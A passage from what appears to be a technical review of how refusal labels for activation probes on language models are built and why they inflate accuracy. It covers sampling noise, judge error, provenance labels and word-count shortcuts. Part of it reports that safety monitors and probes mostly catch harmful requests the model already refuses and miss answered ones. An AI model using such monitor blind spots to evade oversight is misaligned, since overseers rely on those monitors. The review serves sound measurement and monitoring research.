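Garbled text causes a similar problem. Prakash and colleagues found that Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful content, rated some degenerate responses as safe. That rating is reasonable, since nonsense does little harm, but these responses are not refusals. A researcher who treats every safe response to a harmful prompt as a refusal will also count broken outputs and harmless changes of subject.

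### "Cannot" and "should not"

Models also decline requests they can't carry out. Von Recum and colleagues divide refusals into 16 categories under two headings. "Should not" refusals involve matters such as privacy, law or dangerous information, while "cannot" refusals involve missing skills, missing information or a type of output the model can't produce. A probe for safety refusals needs only the "should not" cases, but both kinds often begin with the same words.

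Separating refusals based on inability from those based on unwillingness makes little difference to the count for harmful prompts. Li and colleagues found that only 1% of refusals claimed a lack of ability, while 70% appealed to ethics and 6% to the model's rules. The remaining 23% gave no reason, so a grader would have to guess it from the prompt. Some requests justify both kinds of refusal, such as asking a text-only model for an explicit picture.

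People also find it hard to classify the reasons for refusals. Four annotators categorised 501 refusals for von Recum and colleagues, and each annotator's agreement with the majority was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha, another measure corrected for chance, was between 0.50 and 0.61). The researchers deliberately chose unusual examples, so agreement on ordinary refusals may be higher. These figures measure agreement on the reason for a refusal, not on whether a response is a refusal.

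"Cannot" refusals matter more among harmless prompts. Von Recum and colleagues took 120 of the examples in their refusal dataset from Alpaca, which often supplies the "answered" class. That is a tiny share of Alpaca's 52,000 examples, but it shows that even a prompt written to teach helpfulness may be paired with a refusal.

Mixing the two kinds may also blur what a probe learns. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 types of non-compliance in Gemma 2 9B by computing a direction in activation space for each, much as Arditi and colleagues did for refusals of harmful requests. Pairs of directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4–0.6, where 1 means identical and 0 means at right angles. Safety refusals formed one cluster, and responses to impossible or unclear requests formed another. The prompts in these clusters also differ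 in topic, which could explain some of the separation.

### Drawing more than one response

A model can respond differently each time it receives the same prompt. It gives every possible next token a probability, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how often the software picks less likely tokens. At a temperature of zero, it always picks the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. A random seed determines the random picks.

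Larsen measured how much this affects refusal labels, using 876 harmful prompts, 491 from AdvBench and 385 from HarmBench. Four models responded to every prompt at four temperatures with five seeds each, making 20 responses per prompt and 70,080 in all. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each one as a refusal, a partial answer or a full answer. The stability index of a prompt p is the share of its responses that received the most common label:

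SSI(p) = max over c of n_c / N

Here n_c is the number of responses with label c, and N is 20. For example, one request for copyrighted text drew 2 refusals, 11 partial answers and 7 full answers, so its index was 11/20, or 0.55. Larsen called a prompt unstable if its index was below 0.8.

| Model | Label changed at least once in 20 responses | Unstable prompts | Label changed within 5 responses, temperature 0 | Label changed within 5 responses, temperature 1 |
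|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.4% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 12.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 12.0% | 9.2% | 22.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.3% | 10.4% | 5.1% | 23.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.0% | 18.4% |

Depending on the model, 18–28% of prompts changed label at least once. This measure is sensitive, since one odd response in 20 is enough to count a prompt as changed. The share of unstable prompts better shows how often a label is in doubt. Many of the changes were between refusals and partial answers. Averaged over the models, the share of prompts that changed label fell from 24.9% to 17.8% when partial answers counted as full answers, and to 11.4% when they counted as refusals.

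Copyright requests account for much of the variation in labels on AdvBench and HarmBench, which consist mostly of plainly harmful requests. Larsen sorted the prompts by keyword and found that 89.3% of the 112 copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm. Prompts with words such as "bomb" or "kill" were slightly more stable than others. A dataset without copyright requests would probably have more stable labels.

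### How many changes come from the judge

A label can change because the model behaved differently or because the judge graded the same behaviour differently. Larsen separated the two causes in part by looking for prompts where all five responses at temperature zero were identical, character for character. Any change of label on those prompts must come from the judge. Haiku gave mixed labels to one of Llama's 643 such prompts and nine of Qwen 2.5's 154.

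Qwen 2.5's label changed on 81 prompts at temperature zero. The judge, Haiku, alone caused at least 9 of those changes (11%), because the responses in those cases were identical. The true share could be much higher, since only 154 prompts had identical responses to check. If Haiku were equally inconsistent on all 876 prompts, it would produce about 51 changes by itself. Nobody has tested that assumption, and the two models' results show that a judge's consistency depends on which model's responses it reads. Haiku ran at its default temperature of 1, which probably contributed to the inconsistency. Running it at zero would be an easy improvement.

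A different check used only responses on which both judges agreed. For Llama and Qwen 2.5, the share of prompts whose label changed fell from 26.8% to 17.5%, so plenty of variation remains even when the judges agree. The reduction does not measure judge error, because the filter also removes borderline responses that the model really did produce.

### Other users' requests

Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses to only 17.6% of prompts at temperature zero, even though greedy decoding involves no random choices. One likely cause is batching, in which a server processes several requests together. Batch size can change the order in which the processor adds numbers, and because computers round as they add, a different order can change the last digits of a result. When two tokens are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model picks, and the rest of the response may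 then differ.

Kadadekar tested whether this affects refusals, using greedy decoding throughout. In three small models of up to 3 billion parameters, changing the batch altered the automated label on 0.51% of safety prompts and 0.14% of ordinary test questions. After the human review described above, the estimated rate of real changes fell to about 0.16%, though this estimate depends on one reviewer's judgement.

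A larger test of 15 models found label-change rates between 0% and 2.39%, and safety labels were no more likely to change than others. These rates are probably too high because they came from pattern matching without human correction. Of the changes between answering and refusing, 159 went towards refusal and 81 towards answering. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching changed its text at all (r = 0.909).

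The clearest evidence about the cause comes from a rerun of 55 prompts whose labels had seemed to change. With standard software, 22 labels changed again and 25 responses had different text. With a version of the software whose arithmetic does not depend on the batch, no labels or response text changed. Because the text was identical, this result does not depend on any grader. The rerun covered only three small models on one type of hardware, but it suggests that researchers can remove this source of noise when they run a model themselves. They can't remove it when they collect labels from a commercial service.

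Batching seems to affect far fewer labels than the 5–12% that changed in Larsen's runs at temperature zero. The two results are compatible because Larsen used larger models and five responses per prompt, counted changes to and from partial answers, and included the judge's errors.

### Reasoning models

Some models write out a chain of thought, a passage of reasoning, before they respond. This reasoning may differ each time, which adds another source of variation. Yamaguchi and colleagues measured its effect in four open models with 2,446 harmful and borderline prompts. They generated five chains of thought for each prompt and five responses for each chain. They then compared how much the StrongREJECT scores varied across all 25 responses with how much they varied among the five that shared a chain of thought.

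| Model | Average standard deviation, prompt fixed | Average standard deviation, prompt and reasoning fixed |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Part of this drop is an artefact of comparing all 25 responses with groups of five. If a model fully complies once and refuses 24 times, the standard deviation over all 25 scores is 0.196, but the average standard deviation within the five groups is only 0.08, even if the reasoning had no influence. This effect could explain a good part of Qwen3's drop, but it cannot explain GPT-OSS's, because almost no variation was left within GPT-OSS's groups.

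Individual prompts give stronger evidence. When asked to explain how to commit identity theft, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B always refused after three of its five chains of thought and always complied after the other two. The researchers then supplied only the opening sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue 15 times. The average score was 0.98 when the opening was about trying to work out how someone might commit identity theft using stolen credit cards, and every response scored 0 when it was about someone asking the model how to do so.

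These prompts are not typical, because the researchers picked them for having outcomes that varied with the reasoning. GPT-OSS, which OpenAI trained to reason about safety rules, also behaved differently. On the prompts where its own outcomes varied, the outcome became clear gradually during the reasoning.

A probe at the last token of the prompt reads the activations before the model has generated any of this reasoning. For a prompt like the one about identity theft, the probe could at best estimate how likely a refusal is, and even a perfect estimate would often fail to match the label of a single response.

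### A ceiling on a probe's accuracy

If labels vary from one response to the next, even an ideal probe will get some of them wrong. By a rough calculation from Larsen's results for Llama 3.1 8B, a single response drawn at random from the 20 matched the majority label 92.5% of the time.

As an illustration, suppose that a test set is half harmful and half benign prompts, and that each label comes from one response. Suppose also that every benign prompt always gets the same label. A probe that perfectly predicts the majority label would then have an expected accuracy of

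½ × 92.5% + ½ × 100% ≈ 96%

With greedy decoding, the label of a single response matched the majority label of five responses 98.7% of the time, which raises the ceiling to about 99.4%. Taking the majority label of ten responses drawn across all the temperatures would give 97.8% agreement and a ceiling of about 98.9%.

These numbers are only illustrative. Larsen's agreement figures cover one model and three labels. A dataset that merges partial answers into one of two classes would have less noise. The figures also slightly overstate agreement, because each response is compared with a majority it helped determine. Benign prompts don't always get the same label either, especially if they resemble harmful ones. The ceiling would be different for another model, prompt set or judge.

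The calculation is still a useful check on reported scores. If a probe reaches 99% on a balanced test set, the labels probably contain very little sampling noise. The labels might come from greedy decoding, from prompts on which the model always behaves the same way, or from a method that doesn't use responses.

Researchers who sample several responses to a prompt can also use the proportion of refusals as the label, instead of the majority outcome. If a model refuses a prompt in 12 of 20 responses, the label is 0.6. The cross-entropy loss needs no changes to handle fractional labels, and the probe then learns to predict how likely the model is to refuse.

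### Whose responses count

A refusal label can record whether a model refused or whether it should refuse. Von Recum and colleagues write the actual refusal as r(S, I, O), which equals 1 if the model's output O is a refusal, where S is the system prompt and I is the user's input. They write the expected refusal as r̂(S, I), which equals 1 if the model should refuse and does not depend on the output. Deciding whether a model should refuse requires a judgement about acceptable behaviour, which varies with law, culture and personal views.

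Refusal datasets use five kinds of label, and these can conflict for a single prompt, such as "How did wartime forgers make false passports?"

A provenance label comes from the collection that supplied the prompt. A prompt from a set of harmless instructions is labelled "answered" without anyone checking whether any model answers it. These labels require no work beyond downloading the data. Researchers can claim that a probe trained on them distinguishes prompts from different collections, but to claim that it detects harm or refusal, they need further evidence that the collections differ mainly in that respect.

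A harmfulness label records a judgement, made without looking at any model's response, about whether a prompt breaks a policy or should be refused. A rater might decide that the passport question is about history and therefore acceptable. Researchers can claim that a probe trained on such labels detects what the raters considered harmful under that policy, which is what a misuse monitor like Google's needs. Someone has to write the policy and either pay people to apply it or check a language model that applies it. The same labels can be used with every target model.

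A reference-model label records whether one chosen model refused the prompt. A strict reference model such as Llama 2 might refuse the passport question, and the label would then be "refused" even if the target model would answer it. Collecting these labels takes at least one response and one grading per prompt, and researchers can reuse them for many probes. They can claim that each probe predicts the reference model's refusals from the target model's activations. How well those predictions match the target model's own refusals depends on how often the two models agree.

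A target-model label records whether the model being probed refused the prompt itself. If the model answers the passport question, the label is "answered". This is the only label that directly supports the claim that a probe predicts the target model's refusals. Collecting it takes a lot of work, because researchers need new responses for every model, and again whenever the model or its system prompt changes. With 1,000 prompts, three target models and five responses per prompt from each model, they would have to generate and grade 15,000 responses. They may also struggle to find enough examples of both classes if the model refuses almost no harmless prompts.

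A panel label combines the responses of several models. It can be a majority vote or the share of models that refused:

q(x) = (1/M) × Σ r_m(x)

Here M is the number of models, and r_m(x) is 1 if model m refused prompt x and 0 otherwise. If 3 of 10 models refuse the passport question, q is 0.3 and the majority label is "answered". A probe trained on q is meant to predict how widely models refuse a prompt, which may differ from what any particular model does. Values between 0 and 1 also identify prompts on which the models disagree. Each extra model requires another full round of responses and grading, and q depends on which models are in the panel, so ten models from one developer would give a narrow picture.

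Any label based on a response needs a rule for blocked requests. In about 2% of Li and colleagues' cases, a safety filter blocked the request and the researchers received an error message. They left these out of their taxonomy because there was no response to analyse.

### Combining labels in practice

Researchers often use more than one kind of label in the same project. Joad and colleagues computed their 11 directions by contrasting prompts that the datasets marked for refusal with prompts that a model should answer. These are harmfulness labels only in a broad sense, since some of the prompts were impossible or unclear rather than harmful. The models may have answered some of the prompts marked for refusal, so a direction computed this way can reflect what the annotators considered improper as well as what the model refuses.

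For testing, the same researchers added target-model labels. They sorted prompts into four groups: harmful and refused, harmful and answered, benign and refused, and benign and answered. A controlled test set had 50 prompts from each group. This design takes more work because models answer relatively few harmful prompts and refuse relatively few benign ones, so researchers have to search for examples. But it includes prompts where the annotation and the model's behaviour conflict, which researchers cannot identify in a dataset with only one kind of label.

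Prakash and colleagues started with a collection of harmful prompts and removed those that their two models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, did not refuse. For each remaining harmful prompt, the provenance label and the target-model label should agree, which suits a study of what happens inside a model when it refuses. But the remaining prompts no longer represent all harmful requests, and the selection can make a probe's task easier.

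A filter based on one response per prompt also lets some unstable prompts through. A prompt that the model refuses 60% of the time has a 60% chance of passing, and its label will look as certain as that of a prompt the model always refuses. Requiring five refusals out of five would cut that chance to about 8%, but would require generating five times as many responses.

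## How the choice of label can raise a probe's accuracy

Collu and colleagues used the same labels for all three models they probed. The labels depend on where each prompt came from, on a filter that uses one aligned model (a model trained to refuse harmful requests), and on the instructions given to another model that rewrote prompts. They describe no step for recording which prompts each model refused. Labelling prompts this way can raise a probe's accuracy, because it is usually easier to tell which collection a prompt came from than to predict how a particular model will respond to a borderline request.

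### From five prompt sets to two classes

The harmful half of the dataset began as 3,620 prompts from five public sets:

- 520 from AdvBench;
- 390 from a list of forbidden questions in a study of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals);
- 1,960 from HarmfulQA;
- 200 from DangerousQA;
- 550 from CategoricalHarmfulQA.

HarmfulQA and CategoricalHarmfulQA share a lead author and together supply 69% of the harmful prompts, so those prompts may be less varied than their five sources suggest. The harmless prompts came from Alpaca.

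The researchers assigned provenance labels before any model had responded. Prompts from the harmful sets got a 1, for "refusable", and prompts from Alpaca got a 0, for "compliant".

They then removed duplicates and filtered out harmful prompts that "do not really induce refusal behavior". The paper says they did this by asking an aligned model, which it does not name, to respond to the harmful requests and having a second model judge the replies. Another model then rewrote prompts from each class in the style of the other class until the dataset had about 10,000 prompts. The researchers split these into training, validation and test sets, keeping similar prompts in the same set, and recorded each target model's activations.

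The finished dataset has 4,982 refusable and 5,000 compliant prompts. Only 3,620 harmful prompts existed before the filter, so at least 1,362 of the refusable ones (27%) must come from the rewriting step. The actual share is higher because the filter also removed some of the originals. The researchers instructed the rewriting model to produce an illicit request that violates usage policies, and labelled each result refusable on that basis. They describe no later check that any model refuses these prompts.

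The filter also covered only the harmful prompts. It removed those that were not refused, but the paper describes no similar check for Alpaca prompts that were refused. Any such prompts would have stayed in the compliant class, mislabelled for the model that refused them.

### A filter for replies or for requests

The judge's instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, do not match this description of the filter. Under them, the judge receives ten user prompts and scores each one 1 if it violates usage policies and can lead to harmful information, and 0 if not. The instructions do not mention a reply or leave a place for one, so a judge that followed them would assess the request itself.

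The two versions select different prompts. If the judge read replies, the filter kept the original harmful prompts that one reference model refused. If it read only requests, the filter kept those that the judge considered harmful, which could include prompts that most models answer. The researchers may have printed the wrong instructions or used the filter differently from how the text describes it.

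Either filter would tend to remove borderline prompts. An aligned model is more likely to answer a question about the history of forgery than a request for a forged passport, and a judge is more likely to rate the question as acceptable. With either filter, the labels would still not record which prompts the three target models refuse. Even if the unnamed aligned model was one of the three, the labels would reflect only that model's refusals.

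### What it means for Qwen3Guard to refuse

One of the three target models, Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, is a moderation model rather than a chat assistant. Companies use such models to screen messages between users and an assistant. According to the Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the developers built Qwen3Guard by fine-tuning Qwen3, an ordinary chat model, on more than 1.19 million examples to classify content as safe, controversial or unsafe.

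In an example on Qwen's model card, the model receives the question "How can I make a bomb?" and outputs one line that rates the prompt as unsafe and another that gives the category as violent. It outputs a line on whether the assistant refused only when it receives an assistant's response to grade. Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard* explains that the chat template contains the instruction to classify, so a user's prompt is enough to trigger moderation.

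With its own template, Qwen3Guard classifies a harmful request rather than refusing it. Without the template, it might behave more like the chat model it came from and refuse some requests, but the labels would still not record those refusals.

The probes reached 99.2% accuracy on Qwen3Guard, a model normally used to classify harm. They did about as well on Llama-3.2-3B (99.3%) and Qwen-3.6-27B (99.5%), which are chat models that do refuse requests. This suggests that the dataset mainly tests whether a model's activations distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

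Qwen3Guard also shows how much a score can depend on borderline prompts. To find these prompts in its training data, the Qwen Team trained strict and loose versions of the classifier on one half of the data and had them label the other half, then swapped the halves and repeated the process. The team labelled a prompt "controversial" when the strict and loose versions disagreed. It kept these prompts as a third class, whereas a filter like the one Collu and colleagues describe would remove many of them.

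Users of Qwen3Guard can count controversial prompts as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). The table gives the 4B model's F1 score in each mode on three public test sets. F1 is high only if the model catches most unsafe prompts and most of the prompts it flags are unsafe.

| Test set | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 100.0 | 99.2 |
| Aegis | 90.8 | 76.3 |
| ToxicChat | 69.5 | 82.8 |

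The model's verdicts are the same in both modes, and only the treatment of controversial prompts changes. This makes almost no difference on HarmBench, which consists of plainly harmful requests. On the other two sets, it moves the score by 13 to 15 points in opposite directions, which suggests that the two sets were labelled using different thresholds for what counts as unsafe.

### Accuracy at each layer

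Collu and colleagues trained a separate linear probe on the output of each layer (they call a layer a "block"). The classes are almost equal in size, so guessing would be about 50% accurate.

| Block | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen3Guard-4B | Qwen-3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 89.0% | 88.2% |
| 4 | 95.4% | 90.2% | 93.8% |
| 8 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 97.3% |
| Best in first half | 99.3% (block 10) | 99.2% (block 17) | 99.5% (block 32) |
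| Last | 98.3% (block 28) | 99.1% (block 36) | 98.8% (block 64) |

The test set has about 1,500 prompts, so the best probes in the first half of each model made about 10 errors on Llama, 12 on Qwen3Guard and 7 on Qwen-3.6-27B. The probes at block 1 made about 165 to 180 errors.

The best figures are biased upward, because the researchers picked the best block by its accuracy on the test set. They acknowledge this and treat the figures as a description of the layers, not as an unbiased estimate of how well a chosen probe would do on new prompts. The bias is probably small, because neighbouring blocks have similar scores. On Qwen-3.6-27B, for example, every block from 28 to 32 scores between 99.3% and 99.5%.

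Scores this high would also be hard to reach with labels taken from single responses, because those labels contain sampling noise that labels based on a prompt's origin do not have.

### What the first block can contain

The accuracy at block 1 is striking because the model has done so little processing by then. The last token, a closing marker of the chat template, starts with no information about what the user asked. In a standard transformer, everything that the probe can learn about the request at block 1 has arrived through a single attention step. For one attention head (models run several in parallel), the step computes

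Σⱼ αⱼ W xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector for token j, W is a fixed matrix, and αⱼ is the weight the head gives to that token, with all the weights adding up to 1. In later blocks, xⱼ reflects the token's context. In block 1, it is just the token's embedding, which is the same whenever that token appears, so the head's output is a weighted average of the words in the prompt that does not yet reflect how they relate to one another.

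Block 1 can do slightly more than count words. The attention weights can depend on a token's position, and the small neural network after the attention step can respond to combinations of words, such as "kill" together with "Python". But it has little basis for telling "How did police catch the man who poisoned his wife?" from "How can a man poison his wife so police don't catch him?", because the two questions use nearly the same words. Without a chat template, the last token would be the user's final word or punctuation mark, which is also information about the text.

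The researchers also trained small neural networks as probes, but these were not much more accurate than the linear probes, reaching 90.8%, 89.0% and 88.4% at block 1. The limit on accuracy therefore seems to come more from what the activations contain than from the simplicity of a linear probe.

Other work confirms that a prompt's topic is already available at this stage. In *Refusal-Gated Decoding*, Howard, Su and colleagues (2026) trained linear classifiers on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to sort harmful prompts into ten categories, including violence, harassment and controlled substances. They used 10,583 prompts for training and 982 for testing. The average AUC was 0.903 at block 0 and rose only to 0.937 at block 22, which they selected using validation data. With shuffled labels, it was 0.497, about chance.

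The blocks are numbered from zero, so block 0 appears to be the first block. The score supports this reading, because before any attention step the final marker would have had the same vector for every prompt, giving an AUC of 0.5. The test shows that one block is enough to distinguish a prompt about drugs from one about harassment, and a probe could use the same kind of information to tell AdvBench from Alpaca. The test does not measure how well the first block separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, because all of its prompts were harmful.

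*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) describes a control that would help to interpret the 89%. The researchers trained one probe to separate politically sensitive prompts from ordinary ones, and identical "null probes" to separate pairs of harmless topics, such as food and technology. If the null probes are as accurate, the first probe's accuracy is not evidence that the activations encode anything specific to safety training. A null probe at block 1, trained on as many prompts as Collu and colleagues used, would show how much accuracy ordinary topic differences can produce.

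The error rate falls from about 11% at block 1 to less than 1% at the best block in the first half, so later layers add something beyond word information that the probe can use. This could be a better representation of the request, a subtler difference between the collections, or the model's own decision, but the accuracy figures don't show which.

### A worked example

The treatment of contested prompts can change a probe's score, as in this invented example. A dataset of 1,000 prompts has 400 that are plainly harmful, 400 that are benign, and 200 contested ones that sound alarming and come from the same collections as the harmful ones. Models A and B both refuse every plainly harmful prompt and answer every benign one. Each refuses 100 of the contested prompts, but only 50 of those prompts are refused by both.

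Suppose that a probe on model B has learned only to flag anything alarming. It flags 600 prompts, the 400 harmful and the 200 contested. Its accuracy depends on the labels:

| Source of the labels | Prompts | Labelled "refuse" | Accuracy of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The collection each prompt came from | 1,000 | 600 | 100% |
| A's refusals, without the contested prompts that A answers | 900 | 500 | 100% |
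| A's refusals, with those prompts kept as "comply" | 1,000 | 500 | 90% |
| B's refusals | 1,000 | 500 | 90% |

The probe makes the same predictions in every row. It scores 100% with provenance labels because the contested prompts all come from harmful collections. It also scores 100% if the researcher drops the 100 contested prompts that A answers, because its predictions differ from A's behaviour only on those prompts. If they stay in the dataset labelled "comply", the probe gets all 100 wrong.

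The probe predicts B's behaviour much less accurately than the perfect scores suggest. It is right about B on 90% of all prompts, but only because 800 of them are easy. It predicts that B will refuse all 200 contested prompts, and B refuses 100 of them, so its accuracy on these prompts is 50%, no better than chance.

On the contested prompts, a perfect predictor of A's refusals would do no better than chance at predicting B's. A and B both refuse 50 of these prompts and both answer another 50, so they agree on half. Real models are more alike than this, but they can still differ a great deal, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.5 did on *FalseReject*.

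Now suppose another probe reads B's decision perfectly. It scores 90% with provenance labels, because it correctly predicts that B will answer 100 contested prompts that the dataset labels "refuse". It scores 94.4% on the 900 prompts that remain after A's filter, because B answers 50 of the contested prompts that A refused. The probe that only detects alarming prompts scores higher in both cases, so training with these labels would favour it over the probe that detects refusals.

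Both perfect scores depend on having no labels that contradict the probe. Dropping prompts that a model answers can have a similar effect with real monitors. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) tested seven monitors, including two activation probes. Each monitor's catch rate was 1.1 to 6.4 times as high for harmful requests that the target model refused as for those it answered, even though most had an overall AUC above 0.85. A test set without the answered requests would leave out the ones these monitors are most likely to miss.

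Howard and colleagues applied a harm-detection probe to seven chat models and compared its output with each model's refusals under greedy decoding. On 2,000 prompts from WildJailbreak, half harmful and half benign, the probe's output did not match the models' behavior on 9% to 16% of the prompts. On the 200 prompts of JailbreakBench, which pairs harmful requests with benign ones on related topics, the mismatch was 25% to 38%.

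In most of these disagreements, the probe flagged a prompt that the model answered. A higher threshold would have removed some of them, so the figures partly reflect the threshold the researchers chose. The figures still illustrate the difference between detecting harm and predicting refusals, and show that it is larger on a test set with closely matched prompts.

### When labels that depend on a model raise accuracy

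Collu and colleagues raise the possibility that model-dependent labels contribute to the high accuracy in early layers, but they did not test it. The worked example suggests that this explanation needs another step, because model-dependent labels usually add errors when used alone. Keeping the contested prompts with A's labels lowered the accuracy of a probe on B from 100% to 90%, because the probe had no information about which of those prompts A refused.

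A probe's accuracy should rise when researchers remove the contested prompts or give each one the label of its source collection. Removing them leaves a dataset of easy cases. Labelling them by origin keeps them in the dataset, but the probe then has to predict which collection a prompt came from, which is easier than predicting whether the model refused it. These effects are inferred from how the labels work rather than measured, and nobody has reported how many contested prompts the filter removed from this dataset.

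A very strict reference model, however, can produce high scores without any filter. If it refuses on the basis of simple cues, its refusals can be easier to predict than the target model's. Suppose that A refused all 200 contested prompts because they contained alarming words. The detector of alarming prompts would then score 100% on A's labels with no prompts removed, but would still predict B's refusals correctly only 90% of the time.

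Using one set of labels for several models also limits what the scores can mean. At their best blocks in the first half, the probes for Llama and Qwen-3.6-27B made about 10 and 7 errors on the same test prompts, so their predictions differed on at most 17 of the 1,500 or so prompts. If the two models would respond differently to 75 of those prompts (5%), the probes would still make the same prediction on at least 58 of the 75, and each time one of them would be wrong about its own model.

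If the two models almost never disagree on these prompts, this problem disappears. The probes could then predict refusal very well on this dataset, but almost none of its prompts would test whether they detect a particular model's decision. Running the target models on the test prompts and counting their refusals would show which case applies. This would take about 1,500 responses per model, which is much less work than building the dataset.

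### The possibility that models decide early

The high scores could also have a simpler explanation. A model's early layers may determine whether it refuses, and the probes may be detecting the result. The design of the labels does not rule this out. For example, if a model refuses every request containing the word "bomb", its refusals could be based on the word information already present at block 1.

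Under both explanations, accuracy should be high on plainly harmful and plainly benign prompts, so we cannot use the published scores to choose between them. The explanations differ on contested prompts. If B decides early whether to refuse, a probe on B's early layers, trained on B's own responses, should separate the 100 contested prompts that B refuses from the 100 that it answers. If the high scores come from the choice of labels, the same probe should do little better than 50% on those prompts, even though it scores well on the whole dataset.

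Researchers can also test these explanations by using the same dataset to probe a base model, which has not yet learned to refuse but has learned a great deal about topics and the meanings of words. If the labels explain the early accuracy, the base model should produce a similar curve. If the original probe is detecting a decision to refuse, early accuracy should be clearly lower on the base model.

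There is good evidence that models' activations contain information about their own refusals before they start to reply. Howard and colleagues trained linear probes on the last prompt token of seven models, using labels from each model's own greedy responses. The probes had AUCs between 0.992 and 0.996 on 500 validation prompts. The researchers also chose the layer using those prompts, so the figures are slightly optimistic. Half of the prompts were harmful and half benign, so a probe could get much of this score by detecting harm rather than refusal.

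The layers that gave the best predictions were mostly late, such as layer 22 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, so these results do not show that the decision happens early. The researchers also used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to an intermediate layer's activations to see which word ranks highest. They examined 17 of Qwen2.5's refusals, all of which began "I'm sorry, but I". Just before the model wrote "sorry", that word never ranked first before block 22, and it ranked first in all 17 cases by block 23. They caution that this shows when the wording appears, not where the model decides to refuse, which could be many layers earlier.

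*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) separates the two kinds of information more clearly, though it studies a different kind of refusal. It probes Qwen3-1.7B, which sometimes declined to answer factual questions and sometimes answered them wrongly. Probes could detect from early layers whether a question fell before or after a cutoff date, which is a property of the question. Probes predicting whether the model would refuse or answer wrongly improved steadily through the network, reaching their highest AUC, 0.944, at the deepest block.

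We would expect this pattern if a model first represents what a prompt is about and only later how it will respond. The accuracy curves from Collu and colleagues look more like the curve for the property of the question, since they are already at 88–89% after one block and nearly flat from the middle of the model onwards. But declining a question for lack of knowledge may work differently from refusing a harmful request, and Qwen3-1.7B is a very small model. The decision to refuse might also form early for obvious prompts and late for contested ones, and a dataset with few contested prompts would show only the early decisions.

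## What a probe can read instead of harm or refusal

When harmful and harmless prompts come from different collections, a probe can learn their differences in wording, length or format instead of harm or refusal. Researchers disagree about how much these shortcuts contribute to a probe's score, and much of the disagreement comes from using different test prompts.

### Features that can stand in for the label

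*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) used copies of AdvBench and Alpaca that a probe could tell apart by final punctuation alone. Every AdvBench prompt ended with a full stop, while about 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts had any final punctuation. A classifier using only this difference separated the two sets with an AUC above 0.99. The XSTest prompts had no final punctuation, although many are questions, so some copies may have lost their punctuation before the study began. A probe can exploit a difference introduced by file processing just as easily as one introduced by the writers. Llorente-Saguer stripped the final punctuation from every prompt before training.

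Other differences in style are harder to remove. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a study from the security company Zenity, collected 18 datasets of attacks and ordinary prompts and trained a classifier on Llama-3.1-8B's activations to name the dataset each prompt came from. The classifier was right 89% of the time. Six of the datasets contained only malicious prompts and five only benign ones, so recognising any of these 11 was enough to determine a prompt's label.

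Fomin's probes for malicious prompts had an AUC of 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same datasets, and 0.912 when each test dataset was left out of training. The probes plausibly scored higher in the first case because they recognised the datasets, but Fomin does not claim to have proved this. In a related probe, deleting 14 features that seemed specific to particular datasets changed the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, apparently because other features made up for the loss.

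Topic words alone are often enough to predict a dataset's labels. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, Lee and Kondor (2026) trained a classifier on counts of words and word pairs, without any activations. It reached AUCs of 0.90 to 0.98 on toxicity and jailbreak datasets. On sentiment, where negation can reverse a word's meaning, as in "not bad", it reached 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a method that used activations.

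Prompt length is a less dependable cue. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) ranked XSTest's prompts by character count. AUC averaged 0.508 across eight groups of prompts, about chance, but ranged from 0.21 to 0.83 in individual groups. If the harmful prompts in a training set are longer, a probe can learn a rule based on length that performs at or even below chance on other prompts.

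### Word counts that nearly match a probe

If a probe relies mostly on vocabulary and phrasing, a classifier that sees only the words should do almost as well. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *False Sense of Security* on seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters. They paired a malicious collection of prompts with a benign one, such as AdvBench with Alpaca, and trained a support vector machine, another simple classifier, on the last token's activation at the last layer. Its accuracy on unseen prompts from the same two collections was consistently above 98%.

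They then trained a text-only baseline, which is a classifier that sees the words of the prompt and no model activations. Theirs was naive Bayes, which compares how often each word, or short run of words, appears in the two classes. If the classes are equal in size, the score of a prompt is

score = Σ ln [ P(word | harmful) / P(word | harmless) ]

where the sum runs over the words in the prompt, and a positive total means "harmful". Suppose that "bomb" makes up 20 of every 10,000 words in the harmful prompts and 1 of every 10,000 in the harmless ones. Each "bomb" then adds ln 20, or about 3, to the score, no matter what the sentence says about bombs. This method was between 84% and 100% accurate, and above 95% for most pairs of collections.

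Collu and colleagues' dataset also draws on AdvBench, Alpaca and apparently the same list of forbidden questions. Probes at the first block were 88–89% accurate on it. Word counts might do as well, although some prompts were rewritten in the style of the other class, which may have made vocabulary less useful for telling the classes apart.

Two classifiers can reach 98% accuracy in different ways, so a probe with accuracy similar to a word counter's may not use the same cues. Wang and colleagues therefore also tested their probes on prompts from new sources and on prompts they had altered.

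### Harmful prompts from another source

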